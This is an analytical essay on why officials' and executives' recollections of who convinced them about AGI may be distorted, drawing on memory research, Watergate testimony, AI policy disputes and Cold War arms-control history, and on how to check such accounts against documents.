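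The same could happen with a briefing on AGI. An official might say that she learned nothing new from it, because its content now seems obvious to her. Interviews would then understate the influence of advocates even if everyone answered honestly. Heuer also asked several CIA analysts to recall their own numerical forecasts, in one of the few tests on people doing government work. He admitted that the conditions were poor and the results not clear-cut, but thought that they tended to support the experiments with students.

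### Do people know their own reasons?

An official could remember her old and new beliefs perfectly and still be wrong about why she changed her mind. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot observe the causes of their judgments and give a plausible cause instead. In their best-known demonstration, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, almost all denied that it had influenced them.

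If this holds for AGI, people will cite arguments as their reasons even when the cause was partly social. An executive might have begun taking AGI seriously because a respected rival did, or because everyone at a conference seemed to assume it was coming. Asked later, the executive would probably cite the steady improvement of models with more computing power, which is a respectable and possibly good reason for the view, even if it wasn't the original one.

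Critics have disputed both the stocking experiment and the conclusion drawn from it. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, pointed out that the experimenters could detect the effect of position only by comparing many shoppers. No single shopper had that information, so a shopper's failure to report the effect is weak evidence about whether people can observe their own thinking. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, argued that position may not have directly caused the choices. If shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and tended to favor the pair they had just examined when they saw no difference, the experimenters were wrong to ask about position.

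Ericsson and Simon (1980) drew a more useful distinction in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They argued that people can report thoughts that held their attention, particularly at the time or soon afterward, but become unreliable when asked to explain why they did something long ago. So the official who read about AI for a month in 2022 should be able to name some of the arguments that struck her, but she is less likely to know how much her trust in the colleague who showed her the model contributed. This also gives interviewers a reason to ask about events and conversations instead of causes, as evaluators already recommend.

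Experiments on choice blindness show that people will readily explain choices they never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People detected the switch in no more than about a quarter of these trials. In the rest, they explained the choice, sometimes citing a feature that only the rejected face had.

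Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) used a similar trick with opinions in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. Participants filled in a survey on political issues, and the experimenters secretly changed some answers to the opposite side. The participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they rated the same issues again, their attitudes had moved toward the false answers, and the shift persisted a week later. It was considerably larger among those who had given arguments for the position they thought was theirs. People who were more involved in politics were no better at spotting the changes. Strandberg and colleagues note that long-running surveys have found many political attitudes stable over decades. But most people's opinions about AGI are newer than their party loyalties and may be easier to shift.

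If an interviewer gets an official's early position wrong ("you were already worried about this in 2018"), she may accept the error and defend it fluently. Public appearances pose a similar risk. *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories* describes evidence that speakers adjust what they say toward their audience's opinions, and argues that people who slant a story later remember it that way. A founder who has explained on thirty podcasts how they came to believe in AGI may remember the version they told there instead of what happened.

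An official who gives a vague answer about what changed her mind may not be evading the question. *Thinking About Thinking* (2026) criticizes the assumption in refugee hearings that claimants are fully aware of their own thinking and can account for it. An interviewer who makes the same assumption will trust an official with a neat explanation over one who says she isn't sure what convinced her, even though her answer may be more honest.

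### Keeping the idea and losing the source

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay argued in *Source Monitoring* (1993) that people infer where a memory came from, rather than reading it off a stored label. They use other details they remember, such as a voice, a room or what they were thinking at the time. When those details fade faster than the content, a person can know a fact or hold an opinion without remembering who supplied it, which psychologists call source amnesia. People may also credit the idea to the wrong source or believe it was their own.

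In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students articles on topics such as whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine. Some students believed their article came from a trustworthy source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from a dubious one, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first, the trustworthy sources changed considerably more minds. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because students who had discounted the dubious source now accepted more of what it said and those who had trusted the other source were less convinced. In a related experiment, Kelman and Hovland (1953) brought the difference back by reminding people who the speaker had been. This suggests that people still had some memory of the source but had stopped connecting it with the opinion.

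The prediction for AGI is that someone could dismiss a claim in 2016 because it came from an eccentric philosopher, then find it familiar and fairly reasonable by 2022 without remembering where they heard it.

When people do name a source, they may prefer a memorable one. In a study published as *Phantom Flashbulbs* (1992), the psychologists Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch asked students how they had heard about the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*. They asked the morning after the explosion, and asked 44 of the students again about two and a half years later. Nine of the 44 had first heard the news from television, but 19 later remembered hearing it that way. Many had heard from another person and seen the pictures afterward. A quarter were wrong about every major detail, and several were very confident.

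ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could distort people's memories of what changed their minds, as television coverage distorted memories of how people learned about *Challenger*. The release was public, memorable and easy to date, so people who became convinced in 2021 or 2023 may remember late 2022 as the turning point. They may also credit a ten-minute demonstration over months of reading because the reading left no specific moment to remember.

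The sociologist Carol Weiss found something like source amnesia among officials. *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (Weiss, 1980) drew on interviews with 155 people in senior positions at federal, state and local mental health agencies. Many said that social science affected their work, but few could name a study or connect one to a particular decision. They described picking up ideas and generalizations from journals, conferences and colleagues, then using them without thinking about where they came from, which Weiss called "knowledge creep". The decisions were also hard to identify, because many took shape through small steps that nobody recognized as a decision at the time.

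Weiss's interviews are with officials about their actual work, so they are more relevant here than most of the experiments. But they cannot show how much research the officials had absorbed. An official who had absorbed none might still claim to use research, because it sounds responsible, and then fail to name a study. The interviews do show that an official's failure to name a source is weak evidence that the source had no influence. If the strategic view of AGI reached officials in the same way, a think tank could have changed how a ministry thinks without any official there remembering its reports.

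### John Dean and the White House tapes

Researchers can rarely compare an official's memory of a private conversation with a recording of it, but they can for John Dean, President Nixon's counsel during the Watergate scandal. In June 1973 Dean read a Senate committee a 245-page statement describing dozens of conversations, in such detail that reporters called him a human tape recorder. The next month, the committee learned that Nixon had secretly recorded the conversations. *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) compares the testimony with the transcripts of two meetings.

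The first took place on September 15, 1972, the day a grand jury indicted the Watergate burglars. Dean testified that Nixon began by saying that the chief of staff, Bob Haldeman, had kept him informed of Dean's work. He also testified that Nixon praised the work and was pleased that the case had stopped where it did. Dean recalled replying that he couldn't take the credit and warning that the matter might unravel one day. The transcript contains almost none of this. Nixon did compliment Dean, but later in the conversation and in other words. Dean gave no such warning, and at one point he predicted nearly the opposite, that nothing would come crashing down on them.

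Dean had a much better memory of the meeting of March 21, 1973, at which he told Nixon that there was a cancer growing on the presidency. He remembered the substance of that speech well, perhaps because he had prepared it in advance. But he misdated a discussion of raising a million dollars to keep the burglars quiet, testifying that it took place on March 13 when the tapes show it was on March 21.

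Neisser thought Dean also remembered himself as more central and wiser than he had been. But Dean was right about what mattered most to the Senate: there was a cover-up, Nixon knew about it, and the participants discussed paying for silence. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for this sort of memory, which seems to be of one episode but represents something that happened repeatedly. Dean's account of the afternoon of September 15 was largely wrong about that meeting, but it largely matched his dealings with Nixon over several months.

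Edwards and Potter (1992), in *The Chancellor's Memory*, objected that Dean was also defending his credibility in a hostile hearing, and some of the detail may have served that purpose. Deliberate distortion is a different problem from faulty memory, but the two are hard to tell apart in a single case. Knowing how Watergate ended also makes it easier to call Dean right about the essentials.

If Dean is typical, the invented official is probably right that people were telling her about AGI before 2022 and that she did not take them seriously. Her quotation from the philosopher deserves little trust, and the dinner she remembers may combine several evenings, which is a reason to be careful with well-known stories of a single persuasive conversation. A claim such as "I told the minister in 2019 that this was coming" would be the most doubtful, because Dean also remembered giving a warning when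 the tape shows that he gave reassurance.

### Aids to memory

The simplest remedy is to interview people early. *Descriptive Accuracy in Interview-Based Case Studies* (Widner, 2022) cites an estimate by Bradburn and colleagues that people can no longer recall about 20 percent of critical details after one year and 60 percent after five. By late 2026, about four years have passed for someone convinced by a language model in 2022. An early interview may also help preserve the memory. *The seven sins of memory* (Schacter, 2022) describes an experiment in which people who practiced recalling a story remembered more of it two days and a week later than people who reread it. But practice may also preserve mistakes, so it is best to interview people before they have told the story often in public.

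Researchers can also ask officials now for their expectations about AI, with dates and probabilities, and keep the answers for comparison. This is unlikely to improve the officials' own memories. Fischhoff and Beyth found much the same bias in students who had written down forecasts and in students who only imagined afterward what they would have predicted.

When someone's views changed years ago, an event calendar can help with dates. The interviewer and interviewee fill in a timeline together, starting with events that are easy to date, such as jobs, house moves and births, and then placing less certain events among them. Belli, Shay and Stafford (2001), in *Event History Calendars and Question List Surveys*, randomly assigned about 600 Americans to a calendar interview or an ordinary list of questions about events up to two years earlier, and compared the answers with what the same people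 had reported a year before. The calendar produced better reports of moves, income and weeks out of work, but it also led people to report too many jobs. None of these was a change of belief, so the calendar would be more useful for dating the official's demonstration than her conviction.

Loftus and Marburger (1983) found that people made fewer dating errors when asked what had happened since the eruption of Mount St. Helens than when asked about the last six months. In interviews about AGI, using ChatGPT's release as the landmark could pull other dates toward it, so elections, the pandemic lockdowns and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 are safer. Landmarks may not prevent every error. Dean prepared his testimony by working through a file of newspaper clippings and still misdated the conversation about the million dollars.

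Widner finds that reminding people of events and places can improve recall, but a specific date rarely does. In late 2015, researchers in her program asked about the US military's role in fighting Ebola in West Africa. When a researcher asked generally how useful that role had been, the speaker called it irrelevant because the military's treatment centers were ready only after the epidemic had ended. In another interview, the researcher first reminded the speaker of August and September 2014, when the outbreak was escalating in Liberia. The speaker then explained that models at the time projected more than a million infections and that the military had prepared for that. An interviewer could ask the official a similar question: "Let's go back to the spring of 2022, just after the invasion of Ukraine. What were people in your office saying about AI?"

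Police interviewers use a more elaborate method, the cognitive interview, which the psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed for eyewitnesses. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the original surroundings, report every detail however trivial, go through events in a different order and describe them from another person's position. *The Cognitive Interview* (Köhnken, Milne and colleagues, 1999) combined the results of dozens of experiments. Witnesses gave many more correct details in cognitive interviews than in standard ones, and a few more errors. About 85 percent of the details they gave in cognitive interviews were correct, compared with 82 percent in standard interviews.

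Most of those witnesses were recalling a film or a staged event from a few hours or days earlier. For a meeting in 2022, it seems reasonable to ask the official who sat where, what was on the screen and what she did next. Asking her to imagine a meeting she can't remember would be a mistake, because Schacter reports that procedures using visualization and social pressure have given 20 to 30 percent of participants false memories of everyday events.

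The risk of suggestion is also the main reason to show an official documents only after she has told the story unaided. A calendar entry or an old email can bring back things that no question would, but once she has seen it, nobody can tell what she would have remembered without it. In one online survey that Schacter describes, 27 percent of participants claimed to remember seeing fabricated political events on the news, and they were especially likely to claim to remember events that made the other side look bad. The argument for holding documents until later rests on experiments about suggestion, not on any direct comparison of interviews with officials.

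When an interviewer shows an official old documents, he should separate what she remembers from what she infers from them. In an experiment by Shaw and Porter, 70 percent of students seemed to develop false memories of having committed a crime in adolescence. Other researchers rescored the answers and found that only about 25 to 30 percent had reported remembering the crime, while most of the rest had come to believe they committed it but didn't report remembering it. So an interviewer who shows the official a 2021 email about AI could ask, "Do you remember writing this, or are you going by what it says?"

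Warning people about hindsight bias does not seem to help. Heuer's chapter for the Center for the Study of Intelligence describes participants who could not compensate for the bias even after experimenters had explained it and told them to. Heuer suggests asking, "If this report had told me the opposite, would I have believed it?" An official who says a briefing taught her nothing could ask whether she would have believed it if it had put AGI fifty years away. If she would have, she was less certain beforehand than she now remembers. Heuer says only that this question may help, and cites no experiment that tested it.

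People may also recall which way they moved more easily than where they started. In *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, people who had worked from home misremembered how productive they had been, but seemed to remember fairly reliably whether things had gotten better or worse. An interviewer might therefore get a better answer by asking "Were you more convinced at the end of 2022 than at the start?" than by asking "How convinced were you at the start?"

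Widner recommends interviewing people more than once, particularly those who were working in a crisis, because they often remember more after the first conversation. They may also embellish, read up on the period or talk to former colleagues, so the researcher should keep the first transcript unchanged and ask where each new detail came from.

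## Why might officials and executives misstate whom they learned from?

An official who remembers who convinced her about AGI may still have a reason to name someone else, or nobody. Psychologists call it self-serving attribution when people explain causes in a way that flatters or protects themselves. Such an explanation can still be true, because people can usually give several true reasons for a decision and may mention only the ones that do them no harm.

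Which way an account leans depends mostly on who is speaking:

| Speaker | Likely to exaggerate | Likely to leave out | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving official | The role of superiors and of the official's own experience | Outside groups and previous governments | To seem loyal and independent |
| Former official | Their own foresight | Colleagues and advisers | To protect a reputation |
| Executive | How early they saw AGI coming | Writers and rivals who saw it first | Investors and recruits admire foresight |
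| Advocate or funder | The effect of their own briefings and grants | Other groups, and events such as ChatGPT's release | Donors and boards want results |
| Critic | The hidden influence of opponents | Ordinary reasons for the policy | A policy is easier to attack if someone captured the people who made it |

These motives can reverse when the audience changes. An AI safety group might tell a donor that its briefing changed a minister's mind. If a journalist then blames such briefings for an arms race, the group might say the minister barely listened. An executive who usually claims to have worked everything out alone might credit a famous philosopher when recruiting that philosopher's admirers. Before an interview, it therefore helps to collect what the person has told different audiences.

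### Claiming a share of the credit

People overestimate their own part in joint work even when they have little to gain. In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979), Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked 37 married couples how responsible each spouse was for 20 activities, such as making breakfast. In 27 of the couples, the shares the two spouses claimed added up to more than 100 percent on average. Vanity can't be the whole explanation, because spouses also claimed too much responsibility for unwelcome things such as causing arguments. They remembered more examples of what they had done themselves than of what their spouses had done.

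A think-tank analyst who spent three months preparing a briefing on AGI will probably remember it better than an official who heard it on a day with perhaps five other meetings. The analyst could honestly overestimate the briefing's importance while the official underestimates it just as honestly, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that either is lying. In another of Ross and Sicoly's experiments, former students took less of the credit for their undergraduate theses when the question drew their attention to their supervisor's contribution. An interviewer could similarly ask an official what each of the others involved contributed before asking about her own part.

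Advocates also have a financial motive. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Steven Teles and the policy writer Mark Schmitt say that all advocates have "profound incentives to overstate their own importance". They also explain why funders find such overstatement so hard to detect. American campaigners for health care reform and for limits on carbon emissions both worked for many years with large budgets, well-developed proposals and some business support. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. If so, when a government adopts a policy that an AI safety group campaigned for, that is weak evidence that the campaign worked.

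In Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles looked back on the article and compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. Advocates need to have a bullet ready, but whether it fires on a given day is mostly chance. People who see it fire tend to conclude that the strategy was brilliant.

Researchers can check an advocate's claims by asking other people in the field, but Teles and Schmitt warn that organizations competing for money may judge one another too harshly, and that friends may be too generous. AI policy is a small field, and two people in it can be both competitors and friends. Researchers also make a mistake when they count what is easy to count. Andresen and Gulbrandsen, in *The Role of Green NGOs in Promoting Climate Compliance*, observe that studies of environmental groups have often confused influence with access, activities or resources. A list of 40 meetings between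 an AI company and a ministry would establish access but not influence, since the ministry might have agreed to them all out of politeness.

### Reading Michael Kratsios's account

On July 30, 2025, a week after the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, Michael Kratsios gave a public account of the plan's origins at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and was one of the people responsible for the plan. In the transcript, which CSIS published as *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he says that America has to win the AI race and that its national and economic security depend on leading. He doesn't mention AGI, so his remarks are evidence of a belief that AI in general is strategically important, and only indirect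 evidence of the strategic view of AGI.

Some of what people say at such events is courtesy. The interviewer, Gregory Allen, joked that he had been like an insect when he worked at the Pentagon, and Kratsios replied that the Pentagon's AI efforts had all started because of Allen. Neither remark is reliable evidence of the Pentagon's history. Kratsios also traced the plan to Donald Trump's first term and said that "we have to give a lot of credit to President Trump" for signing the first executive order on AI in February 2019. A presidential appointee presenting the president's plan would have given him credit wherever the ideas came from, so the praise is not evidence of where they came from. Crediting the first term also reflects well on Kratsios, who was a White House technology official in 2019.

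Several of the statements around the praise can be checked:

- The 2019 order exists, and Trump did sign it that February.
- Kratsios said that Trump "set the first national strategy". But the Obama White House had published a national strategic plan for AI research in October 2016, so this is true only on a narrow definition of a strategy.
- He said that a public request for ideas drew 10,000 responses. The White House later published just over 10,000.
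- He said that more than 33 models had exceeded the computing threshold in President Biden's executive order, 10^26 operations. The research group Epoch AI had counted a little over 30 models above 10^25 in June 2025, so Kratsios probably confused the two numbers.

Kratsios's most interesting claim is harder to check. He said the idea of exporting American AI as a complete package, from chips to applications, went back to his talks with foreign ministers in Trump's first term. He had tried to persuade them to remove equipment made by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, and found that the United States had no attractive package to offer instead. The story is specific and plausible, and his travel records and speeches from those years could show whether the talks took place and what he concluded from them at the time.

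But an official would also prefer this kind of story, because in it the idea comes from his own experience in government. Between the two Trump administrations, Kratsios worked for Scale AI, which supplies data and software to AI developers and governments. He told the CSIS audience, without naming the company, that he had spent the last three or four years traveling to get more countries to use AI. OpenAI had also publicly urged the administration in March 2025 to promote American AI abroad. If export packages already appear in notes from the presidential transition in late 2024, OpenAI's submission can't have been the source. If they first appear in drafts from April 2025, the submission becomes a serious candidate, but so do hundreds of other submissions.

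Kratsios did credit outsiders with one idea, saying that the threshold in Biden's order was a number "pulled out of thin air by some think tank" and absorbed by the administration. Within an hour, he had traced a policy he liked to the president and his own experience, and one he disliked to an unnamed think tank. He may be right about the threshold, since Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a research organization, had helped draft parts of the order, including its reporting requirements. That is a good reason to ask RAND's researchers and Biden's staff where the number came from. Kratsios was not in government when they chose it, so his criticism is hearsay.

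### Why naming AI safety groups became costly

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics cited by Politico worried that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms. They also feared licensing rules that would favor leading AI companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

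Horizon replied that its program didn't promote any particular policy, and Open Philanthropy stressed that Horizon was a separate organization. Outside funding for congressional fellows was also not new. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to fund a group of fellows working on AI through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which had been placing scientists in Congress since 1973.

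The reporting established who paid the fellows and where they worked. This is evidence of access, but it doesn't show what any lawmaker would have thought without them. The article did make it riskier for lawmakers to say truthfully whom they had learned from. A senator who said "my fellow explained this to me" could have sounded well advised before the article, but afterward the same sentence could have become evidence that billionaires had taken over the office.

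The accusation became more direct in October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of what AI might become. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser and one of the three officials Trump had told to write the Action Plan, responded that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means getting the government to adopt rules that serve a company's own interests. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a wave of state AI laws that was harming startups.

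Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a week later that startups were among the company's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that the California law it had supported exempted firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Those points count against the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush small competitors. But it may still have expected to benefit in other ways, and a company can benefit from a rule it sincerely thinks necessary. Much of Amodei's statement listed areas where Anthropic agreed with the Trump administration, so even the accused company seems to have thought it important to look close to the White House.

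Both sides of this dispute make claims about motives, and people judge motives unevenly. *The Bias Blind Spot*, by Pronin, Lin and Ross, reports that people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travelers at an airport. A critic will similarly find it easier to see how money shaped an opponent's view of AGI than how it shaped an ally's. When an interviewee says that advocates captured an office, the interviewer should ask what the interviewee saw or read that led them to think so, and whether the same kind of evidence exists for groups on the interviewee's own side.

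After these disputes, a Trump administration official who had learned about AGI from Anthropic or from a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy would have had good reason not to say so. This is an inference from the incentives, and no published evidence shows that a particular official changed an account for this reason. The incentives also changed over time, so an official's 2022 statement about who shaped their views deserves more weight than one the same person made in late 2025. Open Philanthropy's role around the chip export controls, on which officials have given their own accounts, is especially sensitive because of these incentives.

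### Comparing three views of influence

The political scientist Bas Arts faced conflicting claims about influence when he studied environmental groups and the international conventions on climate and biodiversity. *The political influence of global NGO's* (Arts, 1998) compares three views of each group's influence. The first is the group's own, and the second is that of others involved, such as government negotiators. The third is the researcher's analysis of whether the outcome moved toward what the group wanted, and whether it would have done so anyway. The method is called EAR, for ego-perception, alter-perception and researcher's analysis.

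It works best on narrow questions. "Did the think tank influence the ministry?" invites a yes or a no, while the 2023 memo by the invented defense official contains several decisions that could have had different sources. Suppose that the researcher has interviewed the think tank, the official and two of her colleagues, and has found a draft of the memo from five weeks before the think tank's report came out:

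| Part of the memo | Think tank's view | Officials' view | Researcher's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting money for chips | The report prompted it | The ministry had already planned it | The early draft contains the request, so the report did not prompt it |
| The argument about AGI | The report supplied it | The official already believed it | The early draft makes the argument in different words, so the report affected at most the wording |
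| The amount | No claim | Nobody remembers | The draft asks for 40 million and the final memo for 65 million, the figure in the report, so the report probably affected it |

The think tank wrongly claimed two successes and overlooked the one it probably had. The officials were right about the first two parts, but their interviews alone would have suggested that the report had no effect. Treating the three views as votes would be a mistake, because a dated draft can be stronger evidence of what came first than any number of recollections.

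Teles and Schmitt would probably be wary of this table. They consider evaluating advocacy a craft that depends on judgment, and think formal criteria can make an evaluation look more objective than it is. The word "probably" in the last row is a judgment, because the ministry and the think tank could both have taken the figure of 65 million from a chip company's price list. With Arts's method, however, another researcher can see exactly where the judgment was made and look for such a price list.

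The comparison fails when the first two views aren't independent. Suppose the think tank's director tells a good story about the afternoon the official "got it", a journalist prints it, and the official's colleagues read it. Two years later, they repeat it to the researcher as something they know. The group's view and the others' view now agree because one came from the other. The researcher should ask each colleague whether they were in the room and when they first heard the story.

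Influence is harder to detect when an official and a think tank agree to hide it. The official may want to avoid headlines about being captured by outside interests, and the think tank may want to protect a friend and keep its access. If they met at private dinners and wrote nothing down, both will say the think tank had no influence, and the lack of records will seem to support them. A researcher might still learn about the dinners from someone with no reason to hide them, such as a guest from another country. Even then, the dinners would show only that the two had a chance to talk about AGI.

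### Do officials really under-credit outsiders?

Officials may plausibly hide what they learned from advocates, but this is an assumption. One of the best cases for testing it is the influence of Western scientists on Soviet arms policy. From 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately at the Pugwash conferences to discuss nuclear weapons, and other groups later held their own talks. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a book based on Russian archives and on interviews with activists and policymakers from both sides, Evangelista concluded that such contacts at times played a crucial role in moderating Soviet policy. An earlier article, *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995), found that these contacts had considerable success in the 1980s on nuclear testing and missile defense.

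Some Soviet insiders credited outsiders with a great deal of influence. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, describes a 1972 report in which Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, attributed six agreements to Pugwash proposals, including the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles. But Evangelista notes in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that the report was an attempt to justify continued government support for the group. An archive researcher who knew only that the report was confidential and came from inside the Soviet system might have trusted it far too much.

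Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, is a better test of the assumption that officials under-credit the people they learned from. In Spencer's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, he names about ten Americans who took part in the talks or shaped his thinking, and says the physicist Victor Weisskopf made the greatest impression on him. This is the opposite of what the assumption predicts.

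There are reasons to discount Velikhov's account somewhat. The interviewer, Metta Spencer, began by describing him as one of the people who had carried ideas between East and West, which invited him to talk about Western ideas. Crediting the Americans also flattered him, since it made him the person who had brought their ideas to the Kremlin. And by 1997 the Soviet Union no longer existed, so having American friends could do him little harm, though it could have during the Cold War. Evangelista and colleagues recount that American critics called Pugwash a Communist front, while Soviet hawks said it served Western imperialism.

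Other parts of the interview are more persuasive because they don't help Velikhov's story. He admitted that he had not been strong enough to counter officials who convinced Gorbachev that the United States would succeed in building its "Star Wars" missile defenses. He also complicated the simple account of how American scientists came to set up earthquake sensors near a Soviet nuclear test site. A group of parliamentarians visited Moscow with the American physicist Frank von Hippel in 1986 to discuss the idea, but Velikhov said he had already raised it with Gorbachev before they came.

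The Americans couldn't see how much influence they had. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021), von Hippel says of the Soviet scientists he met before Gorbachev took power, "we hoped they were influential but we didn't know". Decades later he was more confident, as the title of his *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* shows. Part of that confidence could have come from Velikhov, in which case the group's views and the official's are again not independent.

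The same problem affects the evidence on the Soviet decision in August 1983 to stop testing antisatellite weapons. A 1989 article in Physics Today says that discussions with American scientists helped persuade the Soviet government, and Velikhov told Spencer much the same. But the article's author had also been talking to Velikhov, so these may be two reports from one witness. The article also reports that the Soviet Union presented a draft treaty at the United Nations that month, and that the draft owed a good deal to a model treaty written by the American physicists Richard Garwin and Kurt Gottfried. Anyone can check this by comparing the two texts, without relying on a witness's memory. A close match would establish that Soviet officials used the Americans' work, though they might have stopped the tests without it.

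Evangelista also lists other influences on cooperation, including the rough equality of the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race and Soviet memories of the Second World War. The 1995 article describes a plan to compare issues on which the outside scientists were active with issues on which they weren't, which helps separate their effect from these pressures. In his review, *The End of the Cold War*, Herbert Abrams (2001) says the finished book compared the groups' roles with alternative explanations throughout and made a strong case. Abrams had been a founding vice president of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, one of the groups the book credits, so he wasn't a neutral judge of its influence.

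The Soviet case suggests, more narrowly, that officials leave out advocates when naming them is risky and may name them generously when it isn't. Testing this would require comparing what Velikhov told the defense ministry about his American friends in 1983 with what he told Spencer in 1997. If the same pattern holds for AGI, it would be worth interviewing officials again after they leave government, when some of the people they learned from may be safer to mention.

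### What a denial is worth

Suppose the defense official says, "No think tank influenced me." If naming one would damage her career, she would probably say this whether or not it were true. She might also believe it and be wrong, because she absorbed an idea and forgot its source. Her denial is therefore weak evidence that no think tank influenced her.

It would be just as wrong to treat her denial as a sign of guilt. A critic who already believes that advocates captured the ministry may say that she would deny it anyway. But if an admission and a denial both count as evidence of capture, her answer can't help us tell whether it happened.

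A denial is more useful when it goes against the speaker's interest or includes a claim that can be checked. A think tank that tells its main donor that its own campaign made no difference should probably be believed, unless it wants to move on to another project. If an official says "I never met them", that can be checked against a visitor log, and "I had finished the draft before their report came out" can be checked against the date on the file.

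## How can an account be checked against documents and weighed?

Visitor logs and file dates can catch a false denial, but they don't show what an official believed. Contemporaneous documents, which people make at the time of the events, can check different parts of an account depending on their kind:

| Documents | What they can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Calendars, visitor logs, attendance lists, event reports | Exposure: the person could have met the idea by that date | Whether they listened or agreed |
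| Private memos, emails, diaries | Belief: what the person seems to have thought at the time | Who really wrote the words, and to please whom |
| Speeches, testimony, published strategies, rules | Use: the person or institution stated the view in public | Whether anyone believed it, and where it came from |

Private memos and emails are usually the best documents for finding out what changed someone's mind, and speeches are usually the worst. Exposure records rank in between, mainly because they can rule out a source. If an official first met with a think tank in May, that meeting cannot explain the argument in her April memo. Speeches are the best place to start for other questions, such as when a government began to use the strategic view of AGI in public.

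Even private documents need some care. An email that forwards an article with the word "interesting" shows little more than that the sender had come across it. A minister's memo may express the beliefs of the adviser who drafted it. Officials also write memos to win arguments, so an official who mostly worries about Taiwan might write about AGI because her director has just read a book on it.

### An exposure record: the 2025 Capitol forum

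On September 18, 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that works on nuclear weapons and other global risks, held a forum on AGI in the US Capitol with the Future of Life Institute. About 80 people attended. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) names two members of Congress among them, Democratic representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, and says others came from organizations including RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

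This is a good exposure record because it describes the arguments as well as the guests. One speaker defined AGI as a system that could "automate the process of automation". Several warned that early adopters of advanced AI might gain cumulative advantages, which is close to the strategic view. Panelists also said the United States could not plan its AI strategy without considering China, but they cautioned against treating the competition as a simple race to AGI. So Foster and Lieu had the chance to hear both the strategic view and a warning about it.

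The record does not show what Foster or Lieu thought of the forum. It followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not say who said it. When the Federation of American Scientists writes that participants "broadly agreed" on something, a reader cannot tell whether Foster or Lieu was among them. Both had also encountered the subject before. Lieu had introduced a House resolution written by ChatGPT in January 2023, so the forum could at most have changed or strengthened an existing interest.

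Event reports can also contain mistakes. The page headed "About this report" describes a different event, a June 2025 roundtable on AI and biology, and lists papers prepared for it. The organizers probably reused text from another report in the same series. A researcher who took the date from that page would date the exposure three months too early and could mistake the forum for the source of a bill drafted in August. The representatives' calendars would help check the date.

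The phrase about automating automation is distinctive, so finding it in a member's private notes from that October would be more informative than the guest list.

### Public statements: the Senate's AI hearings

Public statements are easier to collect, but people often read too much into them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach found three recurring beliefs: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies advance the country's interests and values by building it. According to Leach, people from the technology industry put these beliefs forward and senators took them up.

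The transcripts are strong evidence that senators used these ideas. For example, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." The transcripts are much weaker evidence of where senators got the ideas, and some of Leach's examples happened in the wrong order. Leach quotes William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA, saying that the AI genie is already out of the bottle, and then quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have taken the metaphor from Dally's testimony. The metaphor is also a cliché, which either man could have used without a particular source.

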